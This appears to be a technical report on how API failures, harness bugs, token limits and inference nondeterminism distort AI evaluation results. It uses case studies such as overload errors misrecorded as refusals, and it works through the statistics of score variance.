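In the final test, the backup model recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases. The logs for the other six showed that it had received the full history but left out a detail, such as the day in a date, so Pandey and Singh could attribute those errors to the model. An evaluator who saves the exact messages sent with each request can likewise rule out the harness, although a gateway could still drop messages after the harness sends them.

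### How a retry storm sustains itself

In the retry storm, 100 conversations switched at once to a backup provider that allowed 15 requests a minute, and the harness resent each rejected request after exactly two seconds. That works out to about 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit, so the limit never had time to reset. The retries eventually used up the harness's network connections and crashed it.

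The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, which means waiting longer after each failure and adding a random amount so that clients stop moving in step. For attempt $a$, counted from zero, Pandey and Singh set the wait in seconds to

$$t=\min(30,\;2^a+u)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait lasts one to two seconds, the second two to three, and the fifth 16 to 17.

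They call this remedy necessary and sufficient, but their evidence doesn't establish that. A limit of 15 requests a minute cannot serve 100 conversations in less than about six minutes, however the harness spaces them, but five retries under this formula wait at most 36 seconds in total. The final test also dropped the provider with the strict limit, so its success cannot be credited to the new waiting rule alone. An evaluator who knows the limit should keep the sending rate below it and use backoff only for unexpected errors.

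The size of the loss from a retry storm is uncertain too. *Failure Atlas* gives a 25% permanent failure rate in its introduction but not in its detailed case study. *ContinuityBench* describes a lockout in which the success rate fell to zero. The mechanism is well understood in distributed systems, but the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate of the loss.

### How much weight the catalogue can bear

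Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, a company with its own gateway, so they have a commercial interest in the weaknesses of existing gateways. *ContinuityBench* compares their design with a baseline that forwards only the user's latest message to the backup provider, which scored 0 out of 750. They call this baseline the industry standard, but they also write that a request normally contains the whole conversation and that LiteLLM forwards the identical request after a failure, which would preserve the history.

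*Failure Atlas* concludes that the most serious gateway failures are silent, but only two of its five entries describe silent failures, and it judges severity almost entirely by how hard a fault is to detect. All three public reports come from LiteLLM. The model behaviour layer has no entries because no report met the requirement for a fully explained cause. That gap may reflect where the researchers looked. *Ekka* (2026), a study of the software that runs models, describes a fault in which a server kept working but produced plausible, incorrect text. Developers misdiagnosed the fault for months before tracing it to an error in how the software applied the model's attention mechanism, which determines the earlier text the model draws on.

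Larger collections of incidents don't show how common silent faults are. Ranganathan and colleagues found that automatic monitoring caught about 74% of the incidents they studied, but they included only serious incidents that someone had recorded. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 failures in a personal assistant that Wu operates. A person reading the output noticed about 70% of them. Wu selected only failures that had gone undetected for a time, so the two percentages describe different populations.

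One of Wu's cases shows how an infrastructure error can look like dishonesty. A logging bug put web error text into material that a model was supposed to summarise. The model invented a crisis at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the assistant sent the story to the user as a routine news digest. The bug triggered the false report, but a more careful model might have recognised the error text. An evaluator who had saved only the final answer would have seen the false story but not the bug.

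### What an outside evaluator can borrow

Evaluators can record the client side of a trace themselves. The harness can give each test item an identifier and link every attempt to it, including retries. For each attempt, it should save the exact request, the status code, the provider's request identifier, and the times when it sent the request and received the first and last pieces of the answer. These records can show that failures cluster in one ten-minute period or that odd answers took unusually long to start.

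Evaluators can use staggered retries directly because they control when their own requests are retried. They can also adapt what Dean and Barroso call a canary request. Google's search systems send a query to one or two servers before sending it to thousands, and an evaluator can likewise send a few items and inspect the full responses before starting a large run.

Comparing routes to the model is the closest substitute for inspecting the infrastructure. Suppose an evaluator sends 300 prompts both directly to a provider and through a gateway that uses the same provider endpoint, alternating between the two. If 3 direct answers and 30 gateway answers contain broken tool calls, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the gateway is the most likely cause. Control prompts on both routes can provide a further check. The comparison is less informative if the gateway may choose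 another provider, because the model's weights or settings could then differ too. If both routes fail equally often, the cause could be the model or any system the routes share.

The evaluator still has no access to internal traces, so they may be able to show that the fault lies beyond the gateway, but not whether a filter, a load balancer or one particular server caused it. The error code may also be wrong by the time it arrives, since Ranganathan and colleagues list error-code translation among the operational causes of incidents.

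Staged rollouts are also available only to the provider. Its engineers can install a new version on a few machines, compare them with the rest under the same traffic, and remove the new version to see whether the fault goes away. An outside evaluator can't choose which version answers. If a provider has updated 10% of its machines and spreads requests evenly, a test of 200 prompts will get about 20 answers from the new version and 180 from the old one. The responses won't show which version produced them unless the provider labels its versions.

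## Failed API calls recorded as refusals and decisions

In two 2026 studies, the researcher's harness recorded failed API calls as the model's choices. An early draft of one study reported a 42% refusal rate for a model that had refused nothing. In the other, the researcher found the failed calls but then blamed them for odd results they had only partly caused. Both researchers kept their logs and published corrections, so readers can trace each mistake from the failed call to the wrong conclusion.

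### How overload errors became refusals

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each on the same multi-step task to see how consistently they behaved. In an early draft, Erdem reported that Claude Sonnet 4 refused in 42% of its runs. Erdem later audited the logs of 1,135 calls and found that all 91 steps marked as refusals were overload errors from Anthropic's API.

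The harness retried rate-limit errors but labelled every other unsuccessful response from Anthropic "REFUSED". After a response with this label, it prompted the model again in the first two steps of a run and ended the run from the third step on. Overload errors occurred in 42 runs, which matches the 42% in the draft, and ended 39 of them early. The other three completed the task.

To catch API failures, the harness deleted and repeated any run in which every step was labelled "UNKNOWN", which indicated a total outage. This check missed the overloaded calls because they had a different label.

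Erdem could correct the mistake because the harness had also saved the text of each response, and all 91 texts were the same overload message. The errors also arrived after 0.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 to 5.0 seconds for successful responses, which suggests that Anthropic's servers rejected the requests before the model ran. A filter that blocks a prompt before it reaches the model could be just as fast, so timing alone would not have been enough. But in one run Claude completed four normal steps under the same instructions before the fifth call failed, and other developers reported the same error in the same period.

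The errors also clustered. After one error, the next step in the same run was another error 88% of the time, which the early draft interpreted as a "refusal trap". If 8% of calls had failed independently, about 74% of 16-call runs (the average length of a successful run) would have contained an error, but the observed share was 42%. Errors also became more common towards the end of the seven-hour session. On one of the task's three goals, Claude's success rate fell from 84% in the first fifty runs to 54% in the last fifty. Someone reading only the labels would have concluded that Claude became more cautious during the session.

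The harness could also have missed real refusals, because it did not recognise those written in ordinary prose. Erdem searched Claude's logs for phrases such as "I cannot" and "must decline" and found no refusals.

### A temperature setting that never reached the provider

An audit of the harness's code found a second problem. Erdem had meant to run all four models at a temperature of 0.3, but the harness sent no temperature to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the API's default of 1.0.

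A higher temperature makes runs more varied, so Erdem left Claude out of the comparisons of variety. Claude's 100 runs followed 28 distinct sequences of steps, compared with 98 for GPT-4o-mini. Erdem describes Claude's figure as an upper bound on what it would have been at a temperature of 0.3. That would be true if temperature were the only distortion, but the overload errors reduced the measured variety, because 32 of the shortened runs were almost identical. The two distortions partly offset each other, and nobody can tell from the data which was larger.

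Evaluators can't always set the same temperature for every model. UK AISI's *Using Models* notes that current Anthropic models always reject the temperature setting, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject it while reasoning is on. Inspect drops the setting and prints a warning. An evaluator who compares providers should log the settings sent with each request, since the configuration file may list others.

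### Failed calls entered as decisions

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, had AI agents run a simulated supply chain of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. In each of twelve periods, the supplier's agent decided how many units to make, and each of the other agents decided how many to order from the next company up the chain. Six games gave 288 decisions per model.

When a call failed, the simulation entered an order of zero and logged a rule violation. In the first round, this happened in 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash because the output hit a 4,000-token limit, and in 8 of 288 calls to GPT-6 Luna because they exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute.

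These zeros distorted the study's main measure, the bullwhip ratio, which shows how much more a company's orders swing than its customers' demand:

$$B=\frac{\text{variance of the company's orders}}{\text{variance of customer demand}}$$

If a company orders 12 units in every period, its ratio of order variance to demand variance is 0. If one of its twelve API calls fails and the simulation records an order of zero, the order variance rises to 11. With a demand variance of 4, the ratio becomes 2.75, although the model never changed its order. Deleting the false zero afterwards does not repair the game, because the companies further up the supply chain have already responded to it.

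For the second round, Amar tripled the output limit, lengthened the pauses between retries and sent fewer requests at once. Luna's failed calls fell to one and DeepSeek's to seven. Amar also began to count failed calls separately from violations. DeepSeek had one real violation, while a third model, GLM 5.3 Flash, had seven real violations and no failed calls. Under the old rule, which counted failed calls as violations, DeepSeek would have had eight and looked slightly worse than GLM.

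### Odd results that were not errors

In half of the games, a simulated fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods. When Luna played, the fire hardly changed the factory's average ratio in the first round, which was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it. In the second round, the ratio was 17.1 without the fire and 99.4 with it. None of Luna's fire games had a failed call in either round, although an earlier draft attributed Luna's first-round results to failed calls. The games differed greatly even when they shared a seed, the number that fixes the sequence of customer demand.

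| Seed | Factory, round 1 | Factory, round 2 | Supplier, round 1 | Supplier, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

Amar now attributes these differences to sampling variation and calls the original explanation incomplete. A small difference in an early order grows as it passes up the chain, so the same model can produce a calm game or a chaotic one from the same demand. The failed calls may still explain part of the first-round results, because all eight occurred in games without a fire and could have raised the 63.6.

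Checking the error-free games was a good test, because a pattern caused by failed calls should disappear from games that had none. But the test can't show that the differences come from "sampling in the model alone", as Amar concludes. The calls went through OpenRouter, and a provider could have silently changed how it served the model between the two rounds without causing any failed calls. Repeating each seed many times in one session would help. If the games still differed this much, sampling would be enough to explain the spread. This test would be cheap, since the whole pilot cost less than a dollar in API fees.

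Some findings held up in the rerun. In both rounds, DeepSeek's orders swung more than those of a textbook ordering policy at every company, with and without the fire. The effect of the fire on Luna did not hold up, and Amar says that such claims need many more than three seeds.

An evaluator who has just found a bug in the harness is likely to suspect the harness again. In a safety test, they could therefore throw out a run in which the model really behaved dangerously.

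### Models that run out of tokens before answering

Reasoning models produce hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and this reasoning usually counts towards the output limit. DeepSeek's seven remaining failures each used exactly 12,000 tokens, the new limit, and returned no text. Amar counted them as failed calls, but they are hard to classify because the servers worked and the model did not finish within a limit that Amar had chosen.

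One way to decide is to check whether a higher token limit would have produced an answer. DeepSeek's failures fell from 22 to 7 when the limit tripled, so the limit probably caused most of the first-round failures. Amar doubts that another increase would fix the rest, because the prompts were ordinary. That is a reasonable guess, but resending those seven prompts with a limit of 50,000 tokens would test it. If the model needs more than 15,000 tokens to answer, the earlier limit was too low, but if it is still reasoning at 50,000, the fault lies with the model or the software that serves it.

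Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared providers of open-weight models and found that both provider limits and model behaviour could cut answers short. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the model gpt-oss 120B needed more than 32,000 tokens, which some providers did not allow. More rarely, a model fell into a "doom loop" and repeated part of its response until it reached the limit. Some providers also cut answers off below their advertised limit, and some returned empty answers before reaching the limit.

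The token count helps tell these apart. If it equals the evaluator's limit, the model ran out of tokens. If answers to many prompts stop at the same lower number, the provider probably has its own cap. Empty answers with low and varied counts suggest a fault in the serving system.

Whether running out of tokens counts as a failure depends on what is being evaluated. It does if the evaluation measures what a customer gets with a 12,000-token limit. To measure what the model is capable of, evaluators need a limit high enough not to constrain it. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises checking any limit by having a capable model attempt the task first. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets each reasoning model's output limit to the maximum its developer allows. In safety tests, there is an added risk that a grader may mark an empty answer as safe because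 it contains nothing harmful.

### Three ways to score a failed run

A run that an outside error cut short is missing data, because nobody knows how it would have ended. The evaluator can count it as a failure, exclude it or run it again. Suppose that of $n$ runs, $s$ succeeded and $m$ are missing. Counting the missing runs as failures gives a success rate of $s/n$, and excluding them gives $s/(n-m)$. Rerunning them can give anything from $s/n$, if all the new runs fail, to $(s+m)/n$, if all succeed.

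The formulas work only if no run counts as both missing and successful, so the evaluator has to check for overlap first. In Erdem's study, 61 of Claude's runs succeeded and 42 contained an error. Removing all 42 from the total would leave 58 runs, fewer than the number of successes, because three runs succeeded despite an error. The missing runs are the 39 that errors cut short.

| Treatment of Claude's runs | Calculation | Success rate |
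|---|---|---|
| Count the 39 shortened runs as failures | 61 of 100 | 61% |
| Exclude the 39 shortened runs | 61 of 61 | 100% |
| Exclude all 42 runs with an error | 58 of 58 | 100% |
| Rerun the 39 shortened runs | 61 to 100 of 100 | 61% to 100% |

Claude succeeded in every run that overload errors didn't cut short, so its published success rate of 61% reflects Anthropic's capacity that night more than Claude's ability. Without the errors, Claude's rate could have been anywhere from 61% to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had no such errors and succeeded in 85% of its runs. Because that falls within Claude's possible range, the data can't show which model was better at the task.

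Erdem acknowledges that the harness understated Claude's completion rate, but still presents the differences in success rates between Claude and the other models as findings. Erdem argues that the errors do not bias the estimate because they were unrelated to the model's behaviour. That would justify excluding the shortened runs, but the published rates count them as failures.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how wide the range of possible scores can be on a public leaderboard. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on 48 very hard mathematics problems in July 2025, API errors interrupted eight of them, and its scoring rule generally marked such problems wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight interrupted problems, it would have scored 19%. That is unlikely for a model that solved one of the other forty, but the published margin of two points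 does not account for the missing answers. For an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of 290 problems still failed after at least ten retries each, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The model scored 10%, but could have scored as high as 17% without those failures.

### Why excluding failed runs can mislead

Excluding runs with API errors gives a fair estimate only if the errors are unrelated to how the runs would have ended. In agent evaluations they are often related, because more API calls fail in long tasks, which also tend to be harder.

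Suppose half of the tasks take 10 calls and the model solves 90% of them, while the other half take 50 calls and it solves 40%. Its true success rate is 65%. If each call has a 2% chance of an error that ends the run, 82% of the short runs finish but only 36% of the long ones do. Most of the finished runs are therefore on the easier tasks, and excluding the interrupted runs gives a success rate of 75%. Counting them as failures gives 44%.

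In this example, the evaluator can recover the true rate by calculating the success rate separately for short and long tasks, then averaging the two with their original weights. This works as long as errors are unrelated to success among tasks of similar length. Erdem's data have a milder version of this risk. All of Claude's runs used the same prompt, but a run that was going badly might have needed more calls, which would have made an overload error more likely. The 100% may therefore be slightly too high.

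Rerunning failed items avoids the gap but, like retrying until success, can favour some answers over others. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if only certain inputs trigger an error, those inputs get extra attempts and may be more likely to succeed. It recommends checking whether results for the retried items differ from the rest.

Epoch AI avoided this issue more cheaply with DeepSeek-V3.2, which it ran through a provider with a very high error rate. It drew a random sample of 100 problems and retried them until all were complete. The smaller sample made the score less precise, but a problem's error rate did not affect its chance of being included.

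### What evaluation software does by default

These choices are also built into evaluation software, sometimes without the evaluator noticing. By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first item that ends in an error. UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* states that Inspect does not retry such items unless told to. Stopping is the safest default because it produces no misleading final score, but it is inconvenient in a long evaluation with an unreliable API. An evaluator can instead let the run continue, and Inspect then leaves the failed items out of the score.

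| Event in Inspect | Default treatment | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| An item ends in an error | The run stops | No complete score |
| The same, with the run set to continue | The item goes unscored | Excluded |
| An item reaches a time, token or message limit | The scorer grades whatever exists | Nearly always a failure |
| The model returns an empty answer | Marked incorrect, with the reason "no_response" in standard text scorers | Failure |
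| The grader model's verdict is unreadable | The item goes unscored | Excluded |

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items. The model gets one right and one wrong, the third ends in an error, and the grader's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the third item failed while the model was working on it, the evaluator can turn on an option to score the unfinished answer. If that answer is wrong, the accuracy becomes 1/3, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

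Time limits can also cause delays from a busy server to be scored as wrong answers. Inspect's ordinary time limit keeps running while the software waits to retry a failed request. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes an alternative, the working limit, which excludes most of this waiting. UK AISI's *Scorers* describes a "no_response" label for empty answers, which lets an evaluator later find runs that used up their allowance.

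Inspect's count of unscored items can understate how much data is missing. If the evaluator runs an item twice and gets one correct answer and one unreadable verdict, the default average is 1.0. The individual records still show that one result is missing, but the summary lists one scored item and no unscored ones.

LangChain, which makes software for building and testing AI applications, describes a setting that leaves failed runs out of the log so that the evaluator can rerun only those examples. The evaluator then needs a separate record of the errors to know how often calls failed. Artificial Analysis retries a failed call up to 30 times, reviews by hand whatever still fails, and withholds results affected by persistent API failures. In one of its agent tests, however, tasks that end in an error score zero.

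The right treatment also depends on what the test is for. When Epoch AI compared providers, it counted API errors as failures because the reliability of the provider was part of the question. For its usual model scores, it tries to resolve all errors first, although since November 2025 it has allowed up to 2% of FrontierMath items to fail. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* counts a server error, rate limit or timeout on the provider's side as an output speed of zero, and excludes failures on the tester's own side.

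Amar recommends that evaluators separate an agent's real decisions from cases where a failed call left it with no decision, and publish a count of those cases. *MANGO Arena* now publishes a table of failed calls beside each model's results and keeps the logs of superseded runs. Readers can use the number of missing results to calculate the highest and lowest possible scores.

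## One prompt sent a thousand times at temperature zero

An evaluator can remove sampling variation by setting the temperature to zero. The sampler then always takes the highest-scoring token, so one prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tested this on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. A thousand requests with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

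All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Because every token depends on the ones before it, the eight continued differently from the rest, and the 992 later diverged from one another too. The cause is numerical nondeterminism, meaning that the scores the server computes for each token can differ slightly even when the prompt, weights and settings are the same.

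### How other users' traffic changes an answer

Computers round the result of each addition to a fixed number of digits, so a total can depend on the order in which its terms are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then gets 1,000 again after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

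A model's token scores come from many such sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together as a batch. A large batch contains enough sums to occupy every core, so each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between cores and then combine the partial results. In the example, one core would hold the 1,000 while another added the 4s, and the total would change from 1,000 to 1,010. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which an outside evaluator can neither see nor control.

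The differences are tiny and change the text only where two tokens nearly tie for the highest score. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often near-ties occur in three small models. At about 1% of positions, the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other, which makes the leading token at most about 11% more likely than the runner-up. At that rate, a thousand-token answer would have about ten such positions. Evaluators can use prompts that produce near-ties to detect changes in an endpoint, because these positions are so sensitive to small differences.

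### Why parallel hardware is only part of the explanation

A common explanation for the variation involves GPUs, the chips that run most large models. Their cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order, so the chip might add their results in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation. Thinking Machines agrees about the rounding but points out that the software that runs language models rarely adds results in the order they arrive.

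Two short tests support this. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. Multiplying a row of numbers alone gave a different result from multiplying it in a batch of 2,048, although both results were repeatable. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would therefore return the same answers, but each user sees variation because other users' requests affect the calculation.

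If the timing of the cores were responsible, an evaluator who rents a private server would get varying answers even as its only user. If batch size is responsible, sending the same requests in the same batches should make the answers repeatable. However, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that servers often store their work on the start of a prompt and reuse it when the same text arrives again, which also changes how they group the sums. The second copy of a prompt can therefore get a different answer from the first, even on a server with no other traffic.

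### A fix that is off by default

Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on which other requests are processed with it. Thinking Machines achieved it by rewriting three operations so that the order of addition no longer changes with the batch. In the attention calculation, for example, standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 to spread the work across four cores. The new version fixes the group size at 256, which gives three groups of 256 and one of 232 however many cores are free.

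With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The changes also made inference slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code.

By late 2026, two popular open-source programs for serving models offered the fix, but neither used it by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as in beta, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists it as an option the server's operator has to switch on. SGLang says the option also works above temperature zero if each request has a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but Xin and colleagues found that the answers still changed in all 20 tests in which one other request in the batch used a different sampling method.

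Speed remains the main obstacle. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%. In later tests on larger models, Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Some of the highest ratios came from overloaded servers, but *BlockLock* (2026) also found that vLLM's mode more than doubled response time. Both papers promote faster alternatives, which had overheads of 4–17% and 5.4–6.9% in their own tests. If those figures hold up in commercial use, speed will be a much weaker reason to leave the feature off.

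On a shared service, offering deterministic output to one customer would also slow down others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch onto the slower software and cut the server's throughput by 56%. Evaluators cannot switch this option on from outside, so unless a provider promises batch invariance, they should not treat a changed answer at temperature zero as evidence that the model has changed.

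Batch invariance also doesn't guarantee the same answer on different hardware. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks at temperature zero, using three types of Nvidia GPU. The text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. On a single GPU type, changes in the batch altered 6% to 25% of the texts in ten of the twelve model-benchmark combinations and none in the other two. A load balancer that spreads requests over mixed hardware could therefore produce different answers even if every machine were batch-invariant.

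One apparent hardware effect came from the date in the prompt. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on different days sent the model different prompts. This produced differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems in runs that would otherwise have matched. Cooper and colleagues fixed the date before taking their measurements. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can catch this by saving the full text that reaches the model, including what the template adds.

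### When different text means a different score

Yuan and colleagues tested how much hardware and batch size affect benchmark scores. They ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The largest effect was on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model tested on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Its scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups, so the best and worst must have been at least 17 points apart.

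On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points, although the setups produced different text on more than 90% of the problems. The contrast is partly due to test size, because a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Long answers also add to the variation. The two models that did not reason at length varied by less than 2 points on AIME, while the reasoning models' answers to a typical AIME problem varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for all calculations nearly eliminated the variation but doubled the memory and time required.

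Server load can change many responses without changing average accuracy much. Xin and colleagues sent 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Numerical noise of this size hardly matters for an average score on a large test, but it matters much more when investigating why a model refused a prompt one day and answered it the next.

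### Ten runs of the same coding agent

Small differences can have larger effects when a model works through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, which ask an agent to fix problems in real software. They ran twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times on each task, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A published improvement of two or three points could easily be chance if it is based on one run of each system.

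Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier for any pairing of model and agent software. In one example, two runs on a task from the web framework Django produced the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

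Other agent tests show similar swings on single tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs. The testers reset the software to the same state each time, so leftover data from an earlier run cannot explain the gap. A change on the model provider's side could still have contributed, although random choices early in a long task would be enough to explain the gap.

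Changing the temperature can also change the ability being measured. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at zero with the same agent software. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason and partly for a statistical one. If a model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 varies evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions, two thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the model's answers, which the evaluator can reduce by repeating each question. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance of a single run is the same, but repeats can no longer reduce it.

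### Three sources of uncertainty in a score

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Miller and Wang, 2025) divides the variance of a benchmark score into two parts. The first comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder than others and a different set would have given a different average. The second comes from the model, which can answer the same question differently each time. A test of a remote service also needs a third part, because the whole endpoint may do slightly better or worse in one session than in another. A session is a period of testing short enough for the model version, routing and traffic to stay roughly constant.

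For $K$ questions, $R$ repeats of each question and $S$ separate sessions, the variance of the mean score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{K R}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between questions, $\sigma_W^2$ the variance within a question and $\sigma_S^2$ the variance between sessions. $R$ counts all the repeats of a question, spread evenly over the sessions. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

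Suppose a test has 500 questions and the three variances are 0.15, 0.08 and 0.0001. The first two add up to 0.23, about what you would expect from a model that answers 64% of questions correctly. The third means that the endpoint's average typically shifts by one percentage point from session to session.

| Design | Between questions | Within questions | Session | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
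| 1 repeat, 1 session | 0.000300 | 0.000160 | 0.000100 | 0.000560 | 2.4 points |
| 10 repeats, 1 session | 0.000300 | 0.000016 | 0.000100 | 0.000416 | 2.0 points |
| 10 repeats over 10 sessions | 0.000300 | 0.000016 | 0.000010 | 0.000326 | 1.8 points |

Running ten repeats in one session cuts the within-question term to a tenth but does not reduce the session term, because all ten share whatever was unusual about the service that day. That can include a faulty server, if the load balancer keeps sending the evaluator's requests to the same machine. Spreading the repeats over ten days reduces both terms and costs no more in API fees.

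The gain looks modest because differences between questions make up most of the total variance. Those differences drop out if the evaluator only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed since last week, because the questions are the same both times. The standard error of each week's score is then 1.6 points for one repeat, 1.1 for ten repeats in one session and 0.5 for ten repeats over ten sessions. With ten repeats in one session, differences between sessions account for 86% of the remaining variance.

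Bjarnason and colleagues also kept their questions fixed. With a within-question variance of 0.08, chance alone would give single runs of 500 questions a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The median standard deviation in their experiments was 1.5 points, so ordinary variation within questions could explain most of it. They calculate that at this level an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. As with reruns of flaky tests, this assumes the runs are independent.

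### How much an endpoint changes from day to day

There is little evidence on the size of the session term. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the average scores to daily and weekly cycles, which together moved the score by up to 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that providers may use cheaper methods to generate answers at busy times, but had no server data to test this.

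A single problem is also a weak basis for estimating the session term, which is large only if many problems get easier or harder together. If their scores rise and fall at different times, the changes will largely cancel out in a test of 500 problems.

Even a small shift matters if all the questions share it, although it would be hard to notice in single answers. In the worked example, a shared shift with 0.1% of the within-question variance would have a variance of 0.00008, close to the whole session variance. Averaging over 500 questions shrinks the variation within questions but not the shared shift. To guard against such shifts when comparing APIs with chatbot websites, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent each question to both within seconds of each other. This protects the comparison but does not measure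 the size of the shifts.

Testing once a day is not enough to measure the session term. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks once a day on current models, and the top three often changed places. With a within-question variance of 0.08, chance alone would typically move a score on 100 tasks by 2.8 points, so the changes in rank don't show that any model or service had changed.

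Running the whole test twice in each session would separate the two effects. The difference between runs in the same session shows how much the score varies by chance, and any extra variation between sessions is the session effect. Suppose single-run scores on a 500-question test have a variance of 0.00016 within a day and 0.00026 across days. The session variance is then the difference, 0.0001. An evaluator would need many days of testing to estimate this reliably, because a variance calculated from only a few sessions is very uncertain.

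### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Evaluators usually want to know whether one system is better than another. For that comparison, they can remove most of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions by giving both systems the same ones. A hard set then lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Miller recommends this method, called a paired comparison, and calculates the standard error from the per-question differences instead of from the two separate averages.

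The benefit depends on how far the systems agree about which questions are hard. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their true success rates on each question, and both have the same variance between questions, the first term for the difference in scores is

$$\frac{2\sigma_B^2(1-\rho)}{K}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves this term. Miller's worked example with that correlation gives a reduction of one third, which is an arithmetic slip, since Miller's own formula gives one half. With a correlation of 0.9, pairing removes 90% of the term. The table uses the 0.9 correlation for the earlier example, with session effects on the two systems assumed to be unrelated.

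| Comparison of two systems | Between questions | Within questions | Session | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, 1 repeat, 1 session | 0.000600 | 0.000320 | 0.000200 | 3.3 points |
| Same questions, 1 repeat, 1 session | 0.000060 | 0.000320 | 0.000200 | 2.4 points |
| Same questions, 10 repeats, 1 session | 0.000060 | 0.000032 | 0.000200 | 1.7 points |
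| Same questions, 10 repeats over 10 sessions | 0.000060 | 0.000032 | 0.000020 | 1.1 points |

After pairing, variation within questions becomes the largest term, so repeats help much more than they did for a single score. Wang found the same pattern in real results from many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of typical models needs a gap of about 11 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging over repeats as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures do not include a session term.

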